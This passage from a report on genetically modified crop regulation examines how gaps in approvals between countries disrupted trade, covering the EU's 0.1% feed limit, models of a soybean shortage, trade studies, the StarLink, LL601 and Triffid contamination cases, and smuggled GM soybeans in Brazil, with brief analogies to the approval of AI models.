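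The dossier forecast a loss of €3.5 billion to €5 billion if no American soybeans arrived before March 2010. The largest item, €2.8 billion, was the value of the meal and oil that crushing plants would be unable to sell. The dossier clearly counted these lost sales as lost profit, without subtracting what the plants would save by not buying beans. At the average price Europe paid for American soybeans in 2008, about €345 a tonne, the missing 7.5 million tonnes would have cost €2.6 billion. Subtracting this reduces the crushers' loss to some €240 million, and the combined loss for crushers, feed makers and food companies from €4.2 billion to €1.6 billion. The exact figures depend on what beans cost in 2009.

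The full stoppage never happened. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses applications for the EU, had already finished assessing MON88017 and MIR604, so only the political decision remained. The Commission approved the first on 30 October and the second on 30 November.

That last stage often takes a long time in Europe. The member states vote on each authorization, and approval needs a qualified majority, meaning enough countries with enough of the votes. Up to 2007 they had never reached one for or against a Commission proposal to authorize a GM crop, which left the Commission to grant the authorization itself. The whole procedure took more than two and a half years, compared with an average of 15 months in the United States. In 2009 the Commission could speed up the vote but would have had no quick way to speed up a safety assessment.

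### The 0.1% limit for feed

The dust incidents led the EU to change how it tests feed, though it kept its zero-tolerance policy. Official laboratories in different countries had sampled cargoes and interpreted the results differently, so the same shipment could pass in one port and fail in another. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 619/2011* gave the laboratories common methods and set a "technical zero" of 0.1% by mass. An inspector may reject feed only if the unapproved material reaches that level after allowing for measurement error.

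According to the European Commission, 0.1% is the lowest level at which different official laboratories get satisfactorily similar results. The figure reflects the limits of testing, not a finding that an event becomes dangerous above that level.

The limit covers events that another country has authorized for sale and whose EU application has been pending for more than three months, provided that laboratories have a validated test and a reference sample. It also covers old events whose EU authorization has expired. The tolerance remains zero for everything else, including seed, food, escapes from field trials and events that nobody has submitted to the EU. The last group includes Triffid flax, a Canadian variety whose traces stopped the linseed trade in 2009.

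The Commission limited the rule to feed because most of the imports likely to contain GM material go to animals. Roïz objects that the same cargo often supplies both food and feed. A crusher turns soybeans into meal for pigs and oil for people, so a trace of 0.05% could be lawful in the meal but not in the oil. The practical problem is real, although Roïz represented the crushers and so had an interest in a looser rule.

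The limit would have helped far more with the 2009 dust in soybean meal than with Herculex. The dossier described the traces in the meal as too small to quantify. Herculex had been under EU review since 2005 and would have met the limit's conditions, but American farmers were growing it on purpose and the mills bought mixed maize. If 1% of a mill's maize had been Herculex, its gluten feed would have contained roughly ten times the permitted level. A trace limit protects trade while an event is rare or gets into cargo only through incidental contact. Once farmers adopt the event widely, the importer has to approve it or find another supplier.

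Codex, the international food-standards body, had taken a different approach in 2008 by adding an annex on low-level presence to its guideline for assessing food from GM plants. The annex describes a shortened safety review for an event that at least one other country has authorized. If the result is satisfactory, the importing country can provisionally declare small amounts safe in food and feed while it completes the full review. The annex sets no percentage, and governments decide whether to use it.

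Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues name the Philippines as the first country to consider adopting the annex as policy. Vietnam went further and wrote into law that it could recognize other countries' approvals. Switzerland tolerates 0.5% in food if another country has authorized the event after a comparable assessment. The EU's 2003 law on GM food and feed also allowed 0.5% under certain conditions for a three-year transitional period, but the EU let that tolerance expire.

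### Forecasts of a soybean shortage

In 2007 the Commission was less concerned about Herculex than about MON 89788, a new herbicide-tolerant soybean that American farmers were expected to start planting in 2008 or 2009. It worked out what would happen if Europe had to stop buying soy from one, two or all three of its main suppliers for two years.

If only American soy stopped, Europe would lose about 2.6 million tonnes, roughly as much as its imports vary from year to year. The Commission did not run its model for this case. It assumed that Brazil and Argentina would make up the difference, and judged from trade volumes that the effect on prices would be negligible. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues present this judgement as a result of the model.

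If Argentine soy stopped too, the loss would rise to 16.9 million tonnes. The Commission assumed that Brazil would send an extra 7 million and that other oilseed meals would replace 6.6 million, which left a shortage of 3.3 million, equal to a tenth of Europe's soy imports. In the model, that shortage raised the price of oilseed meal by about 60% and total spending on feed by 22.8%. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues give the 22.8% as the price increase.

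If Brazil stopped as well, Europe would be 25.7 million tonnes short. Feed spending in the model rose by more than 600%, and by the second year pork output had fallen 35% and poultry output 44%. The Commission warned that this case went well beyond what its model could reliably estimate. The annex gives a 2,068% increase in feed spending for the first year, which is better read as a sign that the model had failed than as a forecast.

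Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues review several later models of the same problem. In one, by Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller (2014), European prices were again almost unchanged when only American soy was lost, but roughly tripled when all three suppliers were lost. Henseler and colleagues (2013) also modelled the loss of all three but found that prices rose only 30%. A 2010 report for the Commission by Nowicki and colleagues estimated that meat production would fall by just 3–5%.

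| Model | Suppliers lost | Effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission (2007) | US | Small, by argument rather than modelling |
| European Commission (2007) | US and Argentina | Oilseed meal prices up about 60% |
| European Commission (2007) | US, Argentina and Brazil | Feed spending up more than 600% |
| Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller (2014) | US | Soy prices almost unchanged |
| Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller (2014) | US, Argentina and Brazil | Soy prices roughly triple |
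| Henseler and colleagues (2013) | US, Argentina and Brazil | Soy prices up 30% |
| Nowicki and colleagues (2010) | All main suppliers | Meat output down 3–5% |

Most of the disagreement is about how easily Europe could find other animal feed. Nowicki and colleagues assumed that substitutes would be readily available. Henseler and colleagues must have assumed something similar, because in their model Europe's net soybean imports fell by only a little over a third, even though the three banned suppliers had provided about 95% of Europe's soy in 2006.

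The most alarming prediction came from the president of Coceral, the European grain traders' association, who said in July 2007 that zero tolerance would lead to "a complete halt of vital feed supplies" from North and South America (The Cattle Site, *GMO Zero Tolerance Devastates EU Livestock Feed*, 2007). In 2008 the EU imported 14.4 million tonnes of soybeans, nearly 60% of them from Brazil and a quarter from the United States. Ports did stop American soy in 2009 because of maize dust, but the disruption ended within months.

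The severe cases did not occur partly because people had good reasons to prevent them. Argentina sent 42% of its soy exports to the EU and Brazil sent 51%, while the United States sent only 9%. Argentina already examined the effect on exports before it approved a new crop. The models assumed that trade would stop and calculated the cost, so their results are little help in judging how likely a stoppage was.

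Nunes de Faria and Wieck (2016), in *Regulatory Differences in the Approval of GMOs*, found that the gap in approvals widened for most pairs of countries between 2000 and 2013. The gap was considerably smaller when they counted only events that companies sold and only cases where the importer was stricter than the exporter. By that measure, they found evidence that the leading trading countries had brought their approvals into line over time. Some of this alignment came from the launch delays described earlier.

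Losing a single supplier cost little in the economic models because they assumed that other suppliers had enough to sell, which would not have been true in the winter of 2009. Similarly, a country that approves a frontier AI model late loses little if a comparable model is already available there, but much more if no other model can do the same work.

### An index of regulatory difference

Simulation results depend on the assumptions behind them, so economists have also looked for the effect of approval gaps in actual trade. *Decomposing the impact of GMO regulation on bilateral trade* (Hedoui and Beghin, 2022) measures the gap between two countries by comparing what farmers in the exporting country may grow with what buyers in the importing country may use.

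For each event, the exporter scores 1 if it allows cultivation and 0 if it does not. The importer scores 1 if it allows both food and feed use, ½ if it allows only one of them, and 0 if it allows neither. In simplified notation:

gap = sum over all events of max(0, exporter's score − importer's score)

index = gap ÷ the exporter's average gap over all its trading partners

The "max" means that an event counts only when the exporter is ahead of the importer in approving it. If the importer has approved an event that the exporter's farmers cannot grow, no unapproved grain will arrive and the exporter has nothing to keep separate.

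Take an invented exporter with two customers and four events, A to D.

| Event | Exporter's score | Importer 1's score | Gap with importer 1 | Importer 2's score | Gap with importer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1½ | | ½ |

The exporter's average gap is (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1, so the index is 1.5 for importer 1 and 0.5 for importer 2. Importer 1's approval of event D does not affect the result.

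Because the index divides each gap by the average, it can fall even when a customer's gap grows. Suppose the exporter approves a fifth event that neither customer has approved. The gaps grow to 2.5 and 1.5 and the average to 2, which gives index values of 1.25 and 0.75. Importer 1's index falls from 1.5 to 1.25, although it has to refuse more of the grain on the market. The index therefore measures whether a customer is stricter than the exporter's other customers, and it hardly shows when an exporter moves ahead of all its customers at once.

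### Whether approval gaps reduce trade

The two main studies use a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining how much two countries trade, based on factors such as market size and the distance between them. The researcher then adds a measure of regulation and checks whether it explains differences in trade that the other factors don't.

Nunes de Faria and Wieck (2015), in *Empirical evidence on the trade impact of asynchronous regulatory approval*, studied trade in cotton, maize and soybeans in 40 countries, using approvals from 2000 to 2012. They found that larger differences in approvals went with less trade in all three crops. How strictly the importing country regulated GM imports also mattered. Countries with full regulatory systems and import policies tended to lose more trade, as one would expect if differences in approvals matter only where import rules are enforced.

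Hedoui and Beghin studied only maize, but in 127 countries and from 1996 to 2018. They separated three influences that earlier work had tended to combine:

- the exporter's adoption, meaning the share of all events approved for cultivation anywhere that its own farmers may grow
- the importer's permissiveness, meaning how many events it allows in food and feed
- the difference between the two countries, measured by the index above

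Once the first two were in the model, the third had no detectable effect. The exporter's adoption had the strongest effect, which was positive. The importer's permissiveness had a small negative effect or none, depending on the method and on whether the country was a net importer or exporter of maize. The proposed explanation is that countries with lax rules can buy from more places, so they buy less from each. The published version, *Decomposing the impact of genetically modified organism regulation on bilateral trade* (Hedoui and Beghin, 2025), reaches the same main conclusion.

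The size of the adoption effect is very uncertain. Many pairs of countries trade no maize, and Hedoui and Beghin tried two standard ways of handling those zeros. If an exporter went from approving nothing to approving 30% of the world's events, about the American share in 2018, its trade with each partner would rise by 11% under one method and about 90% under the other. Hedoui and Beghin call the difference "perplexing".

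The finding about the index is not completely firm either. In an alternative version that treats net importers and net exporters alike, one of the two methods yields a small negative effect of regulatory difference. The 2022 paper's summary statistics also list a range of 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 16.99 for the index, which cannot both be correct.

With an index like Hedoui and Beghin's, leaving out adoption by exporters should make approval gaps look less harmful, because an exporter that approves more events widens the gap with its customers and, by their estimate, also exports more. Nunes de Faria and Wieck's 2015 paper found harm anyway, so the studies can't be reconciled by saying that it mistook low adoption for an effect of the gap.

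The data and the index are better explanations. Hedoui and Beghin counted trade only in maize grain and seed. Trade statistics list gluten feed, distillers' grains and soybeans separately, so their data exclude both the Herculex collapse and the dust incidents. Nunes de Faria and Wieck included soybeans, which China and the EU, two very large buyers, import in bulk.

One of Hedoui and Beghin's two methods also gives each pair of countries its own baseline, so it estimates effects only from changes within a pair. This removes many irrelevant differences between pairs, but it can also remove relevant ones. Europe bought little American maize grain throughout 1999–2006. If approval gaps were part of the reason, the baselines would absorb most of their effect.

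Both studies count formal approvals, but a gap in approvals does not always stop trade. For most of the time before China began rejecting MIR162, for example, the data would show trade rising despite such a gap. Averaging over many countries also dilutes the effect of the few cases where an importer suddenly enforces its rules.

The 2015 study supports the claim that, for the three crops together, countries with mismatched approvals trade less with each other. Hedoui and Beghin's work supports the narrower claim that in ordinary years a maize exporter gains more from letting its farmers use new traits than it loses from mismatched approvals with one particular customer. A gluten feed exporter in 2006 could not have used either result to predict that a market of more than 200,000 tonnes a month was about to close.

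Lower trade between two countries also does not mean that the grain was wasted. Mendoza Cuello, Nunes de Faria and colleagues, in *EU border rejections of unauthorized GM food and the trade deflection effects*, found that shipments the EU had refused were diverted to other countries. The exporter loses the difference in price and the extra freight rather than the value of the whole cargo, and the grain Europe refused is eaten elsewhere.

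## StarLink maize, LL601 rice and Triffid flax: disputes over traces

American farmers grew Herculex and Viptera as ordinary crops, so importers were likely to find them eventually. StarLink maize, LL601 rice and Triffid flax also disrupted trade, although StarLink covered less than half a percent of American maize land and no farmer was knowingly growing the other two when laboratories found them. The United States had approved StarLink as animal feed but not as human food. No country had approved LL601. Canada and the United States had cleared Triffid for food and feed, but Canada had withdrawn it years before it turned up in Europe.

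### StarLink, a maize for animals only

Aventis sold StarLink maize in the United States from 1998. It made Cry9C, a protein toxic to the European corn borer and other pests. Cry9C breaks down slowly in simulated digestive fluid and withstands heat, as many food allergens do. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates plants that make their own pesticide, could not tell whether people might become allergic to it. The agency therefore licensed StarLink only for domestic animal feed and industrial uses, on condition that Aventis keep the grain out of food.

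EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink® Corn* (2008) puts the largest planting of StarLink, in 2000, at about 350,000 acres, or 0.43% of the American maize crop. In September of that year, a laboratory working for campaign groups found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Grain elevators had mixed StarLink with other yellow maize, and by an official upper estimate, 124 million bushels already sold near mills might have contained some of it. The StarLink fields themselves would have produced only about 49 million bushels at a typical yield of 140 bushels an acre.

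Aventis stopped selling the seed that month and asked EPA to cancel the licence in October. American mills could send suspect maize to livestock farms, which already used about 60% of the country's maize. Export customers were harder to satisfy. In June 2001 Reuters reported that importers in Japan and South Korea, the two largest buyers, had dismissed an American finding of no link between StarLink and allergies (reprinted in GMWatch's *StarLink report unscientific doesn't absolve fails to soothe*).

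In *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, Carter and Smith (2007) found that the incident lowered American maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year. They compared maize with a substitute crop, the method that Han and Garcia later applied to Viptera, so the 6.8% figure may also be somewhat too high. The discount applied to the whole crop, including the more than 99% that was not StarLink. Federal price-support payments covered part of farmers' losses, so taxpayers bore some of the cost.

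Aventis paid for much of the clean-up. Under pressure from the attorneys general of 17 states, it gave farmers 25 cents a bushel above the market price to send unsold StarLink maize to non-food uses, according to *StarLink's Impacts on the Farm Economy*, by the American advocacy group IATP. In 2003 it settled for $110 million with maize farmers who had not grown StarLink. Aventis and its successor supplied test kits to more than 400 mills and grain handlers, which ran over 4 million tests. The share of maize testing positive fell from about 9.5% in the spring and summer of 2001 to 0.01% in 2005–06. In 2008 EPA advised ending the tests because removing the few remaining positive loads barely reduced how much Cry9C people ate.

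### LL601, a rice from old field trials

LL601 came from the same business, which the German company Bayer bought in 2002. The rice tolerated the weedkiller glufosinate, and researchers grew it in American field trials between 1998 and 2001. The business then dropped it without asking any country to approve it for sale.

In January 2006 an export customer of Riceland Foods, an Arkansas farmers' cooperative, found GM material in its rice. Bayer later identified the material as LL601, and the US Department of Agriculture announced the discovery on 18 August. Laboratories found LL601 in seed of Cheniere, a popular long-grain variety from Louisiana State University, which had also hosted trials of LL601. Government investigators worked for more than a year but could not establish whether pollen or mixed seed had carried LL601 into Cheniere, and they took no action against Bayer.

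Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, and the EU required every cargo to be tested. Rice futures fell within days, a drop that farmers' lawyers valued at about $150 million. The EU kept its emergency rules until 2010. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 farmers. Syngenta later paid roughly twice as much over Viptera.

The Department of Agriculture approved LL601 in November 2006, three months after announcing the discovery. Two related rices containing the same protein had already passed American review. After the approval, the traces counted as low-level presence rather than adventitious presence, but the rice was still not legal in Europe or Japan.

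### Triffid, a flax that had been withdrawn

The University of Saskatchewan developed Triffid flax to grow in soil containing residues of certain weedkillers. Canada approved it as feed in 1996 and as food in 1998. European importers, who then bought about half of Canada's flax, said they would stop buying it if farmers grew a GM variety commercially. Ryan and Smyth (2012), in *Economic Implications of Low-level Presence in a Zero-Tolerance European Import Market*, describe how the industry tried to get rid of Triffid. Growers had already produced about 5,000 tonnes of seed. A plant in Manitoba crushed it, and the meal went to livestock feed and the oil to industrial uses. The university burned its breeding stock, and Canada cancelled the variety's registration in 2001.

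In 2009 European laboratories found GM material in Canadian flax, and in September a German company reported Triffid in bakery and cereal products. The EU halted imports of Canadian flax, and its food-alert system recorded 111 notifications over the next sixteen months. Contaminated flax had gone to 34 countries by the end of October 2009, according to *Briefing to Members of Parliament* by CBAN, a Canadian group critical of GM crops.

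Nobody has proved how the seed survived. Flax mostly pollinates itself, so pollen is unlikely to be the main route. Seed can lie in a field and sprout in later years, and wet flax seed sticks to machinery. Some people alleged that growers had kept seed back in the hope that Europe would later accept it. The university's own seed had also spread the contamination. *Genetics, structure, and prevalence of FP967 (CDC Triffid) T-DNA in flax* (Young, Hammerlindl and colleagues, 2015) reports Triffid DNA in the breeder seed of two older varieties. Breeder seed is the stock from which all later seed of a variety descends.

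Canada and the EU agreed on a testing system for flax in October 2009. Laboratories tested farmers' grain, then grain at elevators and ports, and exporters could not send a lot to Europe if it tested positive at 0.01% or more. At first, the port samples came from grain being loaded onto ships, so a ship might be at sea for days before the result arrived. The industry then began testing before loading. It also rebuilt its main varieties from individual plants that tested negative, and grew the new seed in New Zealand on land where no flax had been grown for at least five years.

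The price of flax fell as low as $6 a bushel, according to The Western Producer, a Canadian farm newspaper. By February 2011 it had reached $15.91, helped by the testing agreement and by Chinese buyers, who bought most of the available flax in early 2010. Exports to Europe did not recover in the same way.

| Crop year | Canadian flax exports to the EU (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Before detection | 400,000 |
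| 2009/10 | 270,000 |
| 2010/11 | 220,000 |
| 2011/12 (forecast) | 200,000 |
| 2012/13 (estimate) | 65,000 |

The figures up to 2011/12 appear in Booker and Lamb (2012), *Quantification of Low-level GM Seed Presence in Canadian Commercial Flax Stocks*, and came from the head of the Flax Council of Canada. The last figure is from Penner (2013), *The Benefits and Dangers of High Flax Prices*. Triffid caused only part of the fall. Bad weather held back planting in 2010 and 2011, and farmers in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan grew more flax to supply Europe, though they did so partly because Canada's exports had stopped. European buyers then had little reason to return to a supplier whose cargoes needed extra tests. In 2016 Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues reported that Canada's flax exports were still less than half their earlier level.

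Ryan and Smyth estimate that the Triffid dispute directly cost Canada C$29.1 million up to 2011, made up of C$12 million for delayed and quarantined ships, C$3.9 million for tests, and C$13.2 million for segregating grain and related work. The estimate leaves out lost sales and lower prices. European trade associations put the costs on their side at more than C$50 million. Farmers paid for tests on their own grain, and grain companies paid once it had left the farm. The seed company that had multiplied and distributed Triffid for the university had gone into receivership in 2008.

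In a survey of flax growers, 52 of 272 respondents said they had sold less of their 2009 crop because of Triffid, and more than half of those 52 had sold none. The questionnaire went to about 8,000 growers, so the respondents may over-represent those who suffered most. One grower said "We didn't make Triffid flax" and asked why farmers were paying for tests.

The testing system outlasted the contamination by years. Oils & Fats International's *Non-tariff barrier ends for Canadian flaxseed exports to EU* reports that Canadian officials received no positive results from grain bins bound for Europe after June 2013. Canada asked the EU to end the system in 2024. Global Affairs Canada's *The Seventeenth Canada-EU Dialogue on Biotech Market Access Issues* (2026) reports that the request was still pending in December 2025, although Japan's protocol had already ended. The EU requirement lapsed on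 1 May 2026, almost seventeen years after the discovery. About a third of Canada's flaxseed exports by value went to the EU in 2025, while estimates of Europe's share before 2009 range from 60% to 80%.

### Detection limits and false positives

A detection limit depends on sample size as well as test sensitivity. StarLink test strips could detect about one kernel in 800. The flax test uses 60 grams of seed, or about 10,000 seeds, and is designed to detect a single GM seed among them.

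When contamination is rarer than that, the result is largely a matter of luck. Suppose, as an illustration, that a lot contains one GM seed in every 100,000. The chance that a sample of 10,000 seeds includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Accurate tests would therefore miss the contamination nine times out of ten. Some farmers told Ryan and Smyth that the tests were a joke because the same flax had tested positive once and negative the next time, but both results could have been correct.

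A clean lot can also test positive, for instance if stray DNA gets into the sample at the laboratory. If each test has a false-positive rate e, a cargo undergoes n independent tests, and one positive is enough for rejection, then

chance that a clean cargo fails = 1 − (1 − e)^n

The percentages below are illustrative and do not describe any particular cargo.

| Tests per cargo | Error rate 0.1% per test | Error rate 1% per test |
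|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 33.1% |

Suppose that 1,000 cargoes each undergo 16 tests with a 1% false-positive rate, and only 50 of them contain the unapproved seed. About 141 of the 950 clean cargoes would fail at least one test. Even if the tests caught all 50 contaminated cargoes, nearly three-quarters of the rejected cargoes would be clean. As contamination becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the positives.

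Booker and Lamb use a false-positive rate of 0.6% for the real flax test. At that rate, 16 tests along the route from farm to port would reject about 9% of clean lots. Retesting every positive sample would reduce false alarms but also let through some contaminated lots whose second sample happened to contain no GM seed. When USDA retested StarLink samples in its laboratory in 2004–05, using the same kind of strip, three-quarters of those that had tested positive in the field were negative. A more sensitive method still found a trace in most of these, so only about a fifth of the original positives showed no trace.

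Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues suggest that the Triffid detections may have been false positives. Citing Booker and Lamb, they write that the flax had no specific marker and that the levels were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Alan McHughen, one of the paper's four authors, developed Triffid.

Booker and Lamb's data support this only for some of the seed. Pedigreed seed, which growers buy for planting, produced 4 positive lots out of 217 in 2011, about what false positives alone would yield. Commercial grain had more positives than false positives would explain. In one group of 246 lots from 2009, each tested four times, 77 were positive, compared with about 6 expected from error. Tests of railway wagons gave 50 positives out of 988, about twice the expected number. Booker and Lamb conclude that Triffid was present throughout the commercial supply, at between one seed in a million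 and one in 100,000.

The repeated tests strengthen the case. Booker and Lamb had separate results for all four tests on 4,969 lots, and 17 lots tested positive every time. If errors were independent, a clean lot would have about a one in 800 million chance of testing positive all four times. Errors within one laboratory may not be fully independent, but that could hardly explain 17 such lots. False alarms were still common. If every lot had been clean, about 118 would have tested positive at least once. In fact 327 did, so perhaps a third of those were clean.

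The claim that Triffid had no specific marker was also out of date by 2016, because Young and colleagues had published a test for the site where the foreign DNA was inserted into the flax genome. The test could confirm which event was present, but it was less sensitive than the commercial test and so of limited use for bulk cargoes.

By the same arithmetic, a safe frontier model is more likely to fail at least one test if several governments test it separately and their errors are independent.

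### Harm to health and harm from illegality

Of the three crops, only StarLink raised an open question about health when its traces were discovered. After news of the recalls, people reported falling ill from food containing maize. The US Food and Drug Administration passed reports on 51 people to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001) concluded that 28 had symptoms consistent with an allergic reaction. Most of the others had symptoms or timing that did not fit an allergic reaction, or had eaten with someone who also fell ill, which suggested an infection.

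Investigators interviewed 24 of the 28 and obtained blood from 17. They tested the blood for IgE antibodies to Cry9C, since IgE causes immediate allergic reactions. For comparison, they used blood from six people with many allergies and 21 samples stored since before 1996, when nobody had grown StarLink. The FDA laboratory did not know which sample was which. A reading counted as positive if it was above 2.5 times the average for the stored samples. In the first run, the threshold was 0.245 and the highest patient reading was 0.107. No patient's blood tested positive in any run, and a second laboratory obtained very similar results.

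The study found no evidence that StarLink had caused the reactions but could not rule this out. The laboratory had no blood from a person known to be allergic to Cry9C, so it could check its test only with blood from immunized goats. Some food allergies also leave no detectable IgE. EPA's scientific advisers judged that Cry9C had a "medium likelihood" of being a potential allergen, but that the small amounts in food made allergic reactions improbable. The advisers could not name a safe level, so EPA refused to make traces legal. In 2008 the agency wrote that no report since 2001 had reliably linked an allergic reaction to the protein.

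Regulators had already reviewed Triffid as food. Health Canada's *Novel food information* called it as safe and nutritious as other commercial flax, and Rulis, an FDA official, told the developers that the agency had no further questions. His letter relied on the developers' own safety assessment. Canadian farmers and exporters lost money because European law prohibited the seed and customers did not want it, so their losses are not evidence of danger. Legalizing traces might not have brought back every customer, since European buyers had threatened to leave in the 1990s even though Canadian regulators had found the crop safe.

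Critics of the industry reply that regulation exists partly to keep unapproved products out of food. After the CDC study, the biologist Rebecca Goldburg, of the campaign group Environmental Defense, said that consumers should not have to bear health risks because Aventis had failed to contain StarLink. Drawing on its own difficulties, CDC urged that regulators assess a GM food's potential to cause allergies before people can eat it. In the Triffid case, CBAN asked who would pay and who was liable, and wanted Canada to consider economic effects before approving a crop.

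LL601 is the critics' strongest case. A rice from trials that ended in 2001 reached supermarkets by a route that investigators never identified. Its protein had already passed review, but the same route could have carried one that nobody had assessed. A regulator that ignored every harmless trace would miss such failures until one caused harm.

That is a good reason to investigate a trace and make the developer pay for the clean-up, but a weaker reason to reject every cargo for years afterwards. Booker and Lamb, who work at the university that created Triffid, call the flax contamination "largely inconsequential" and want trading countries to accept low levels. Their argument is strongest for a product that other regulators have already assessed, such as Triffid. It would not have applied to StarLink in 2000, when even the American regulator could not say whether the protein was safe to eat.

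## Smuggled soybeans in Brazil: when farmers do not wait for approval

Farmers in southern Brazil knowingly planted an unapproved soybean on most of a state's soybean land, whereas LL601 rice and Triffid flax spread without farmers knowing it. The soybean was Monsanto's Roundup Ready, which survives the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Argentina released it to farmers in 1996. Smuggled Argentine seed reached Brazil at about the same time, but Brazil did not permanently legalize the crop until 2005.

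### Across the border from Argentina

*Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that Roundup Ready soybeans made up about 90% of Argentina's soybean crop by 2001. Monsanto had no patent on the trait there. Argentine law required certified seed, but the government did not enforce it, so farmers saved part of each harvest to plant or sell. This created a large black market in cheap seed across the border from Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state.

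Brazil's biosafety commission approved the soybean for planting in September 1998. Greenpeace and a consumer institute sued, demanding an environmental impact study first, and in 1999 a court suspended the approval before anyone had lawfully planted the crop. The appeal went to a panel of three judges, who had still not ruled in October 2003.

Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul had already been growing smuggled seed for two or three seasons when the court intervened, according to a press report that IATP republished. "Bags of it just fall from trucks and people plant it," one of them joked. The lawsuit did not start the smuggling, but it removed the chance to replace the smuggled seed with legal seed.

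Planting GM soybeans was a crime, so the figures for how much was planted are estimates by traders, farm leaders and officials. Private estimates put the GM share of the state's 2002/03 crop at 70% or more (eFeedLink's *Brazil Soy State Pushes For Emergency GMO Rules* (2003)), and Schnepf gives 80%. For Brazil as a whole, USDA estimated 10–20%, and some traders estimated 30%. Carlos Speroto, president of the state's farm federation, expected 90% of the next harvest of 11 million tonnes to be GM (Agência Brasil's *President of Farsul says that 90% of the next soybean crop will be transgenic* (2003)). Farm leaders had a reason to guess high, because they were arguing that there were too many offenders to prosecute.

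The agriculture ministry later estimated that farmers had planted 2.78 million hectares of GM soybeans in 2003/04 and harvested 4.1 million tonnes, less than half of what Speroto's forecast implied. But that is a yield of only 1.5 tonnes a hectare, about half the normal level, so a poor harvest probably explains much of the difference.

### Three decrees and a law

The government gave way in 2003, partly because of a Chinese rule. China, the world's largest soybean importer, had announced in 2001 that it would accept GM soybeans only if the exporting country had approved them. In January 2003 it turned down Brazil's first application, in part because Brazil did not officially acknowledge growing any. Farm groups were also pressing for a way to sell the coming harvest. In late March, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva issued a temporary decree that allowed farmers to sell the harvest at home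 and abroad.

Farmers were supposed to return to conventional seed afterwards, but they had saved GM seed and planting was due in October. On 25 September, after hesitating for days, Vice President José Alencar signed a second decree (Agência Brasil, *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop*, 2003). It let farmers plant the seed they already had, in practice only in Rio Grande do Sul. Growers who wanted to sell the crop had to promise not to buy seed of untraced origin again.

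The third decree followed on 14 October 2004, when planting had already begun. Câmara dos Deputados' *Medida Provisória nº 223, de 2004* (2004), a briefing for Brazil's lower house of parliament, reports the ministry's justification that many growers had only GM seed in store and could lose the whole season without a decree. It also records that the earlier decrees had legalized harvests but forbidden farmers to replant from them, and that the government later lifted this ban.

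A biosafety law of March 2005 ended the run of decrees and made the crop permanently legal. According to *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy*, a Dutch study, Brazil had been slow partly because nobody was sure which body had the final say over GM crops, and the law settled that too. The government then had to get the smuggled seed out of circulation. A presidential decree ordered the agriculture ministry to arrange for farmers in Rio Grande do Sul to exchange their saved grain for certified seed in time for the 2006/07 crop.

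### Why the ban failed

Soybeans pollinate themselves, so a farmer's saved grain carries the trait into the next crop. More than 80% of the state's farmers planted their own saved seed in 2003/04, and almost all soybean growers there had less than 50 hectares. One smuggled truckload of seed could therefore supply a district within a few seasons, much as one downloaded AI model can be copied any number of times.

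Each farmer's gain was large and immediate, while any environmental damage would have fallen mostly on other people. Farmers told reporters that Roundup Ready cut their herbicide costs by about 20%. They also avoided the technology fee that American growers paid, which Schnepf estimates at $24.60 a hectare, or nearly $9 a tonne. Brazilian soybeans sold for $160 to $215 a tonne at the time.

The penalty was up to three years in prison, but first offenders usually got a fine and community service. In February 2003, when most of the state's crop was illegal, a police investigator was working on 20 cases, according to GMWatch's *Brazil police sampling crops for illicit GM soy* (2003). The agriculture minister wanted to legalize the crop and the environment minister did not, but both agreed that strictly enforcing the law would mean burning the harvest and jailing its growers.

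Buyers gave farmers little reason to stop. Some 30 countries had approved the soybean for import or planting, and no premium for conventional soybeans was high enough to offset the savings. Even the Chinese rule put pressure on Brazil's government to legalize the crop rather than on farmers to give it up.

### What safety review and Monsanto lost

Brazil's own commission and many foreign regulators had assessed the soybean, but Brazil lost the chance to study its environmental effects before farmers planted it on a large scale. Campaigners feared that glyphosate tolerance would spread to neighbouring plants, and the environment minister was still asking for a study in 2003. The government suspended the review instead of completing it. Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 10.814, de 15 de dezembro de 2003* (2003) exempted saved GM seed from the biosafety law and from parts of environmental law, but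 kept GM soybeans out of nature reserves, indigenous lands and areas that protect drinking water.

Smugglers could have brought in a riskier crop by the same route. In 2005 a state legislator reported a local company for selling GM maize seed, apparently also from Argentina (Osava, 2005, *Contraband Transgenic Maize Causes Alarm*). Experts warned that the environmental effects could be worse than those of the soybeans.

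Congress voted to make both growers and patent holders liable for damage from the soybeans. Lula vetoed the clause on patent holders, partly because the seed had entered the country illegally. The veto left growers solely liable.

Monsanto at first collected nothing. At the American rate, the fee on 2.78 million hectares would come to roughly $68 million a season. The company could not control who had the seed, but almost every farmer had to sell the harvest to a grain buyer. In September 2003 it announced it would charge farmers when they sold their grain, and by 2006 grain buyers across the country were collecting royalties on its behalf. Farmers who could not show that they had bought licensed seed paid on their grain instead.

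The trade in illegal seed continued after the ban ended. A 2025 study for CropLife Brasil, an industry group, estimated that illegal seed covered 11% of Brazil's soybean area and 28% in Rio Grande do Sul (AgriBrasilis' *Illegal Seeds Market in Brazil Reaches 11% of Soybean Area*). Approval removed one reason to buy illegal seed, but illegal seed was still cheaper.

### Insect-resistant cotton in India

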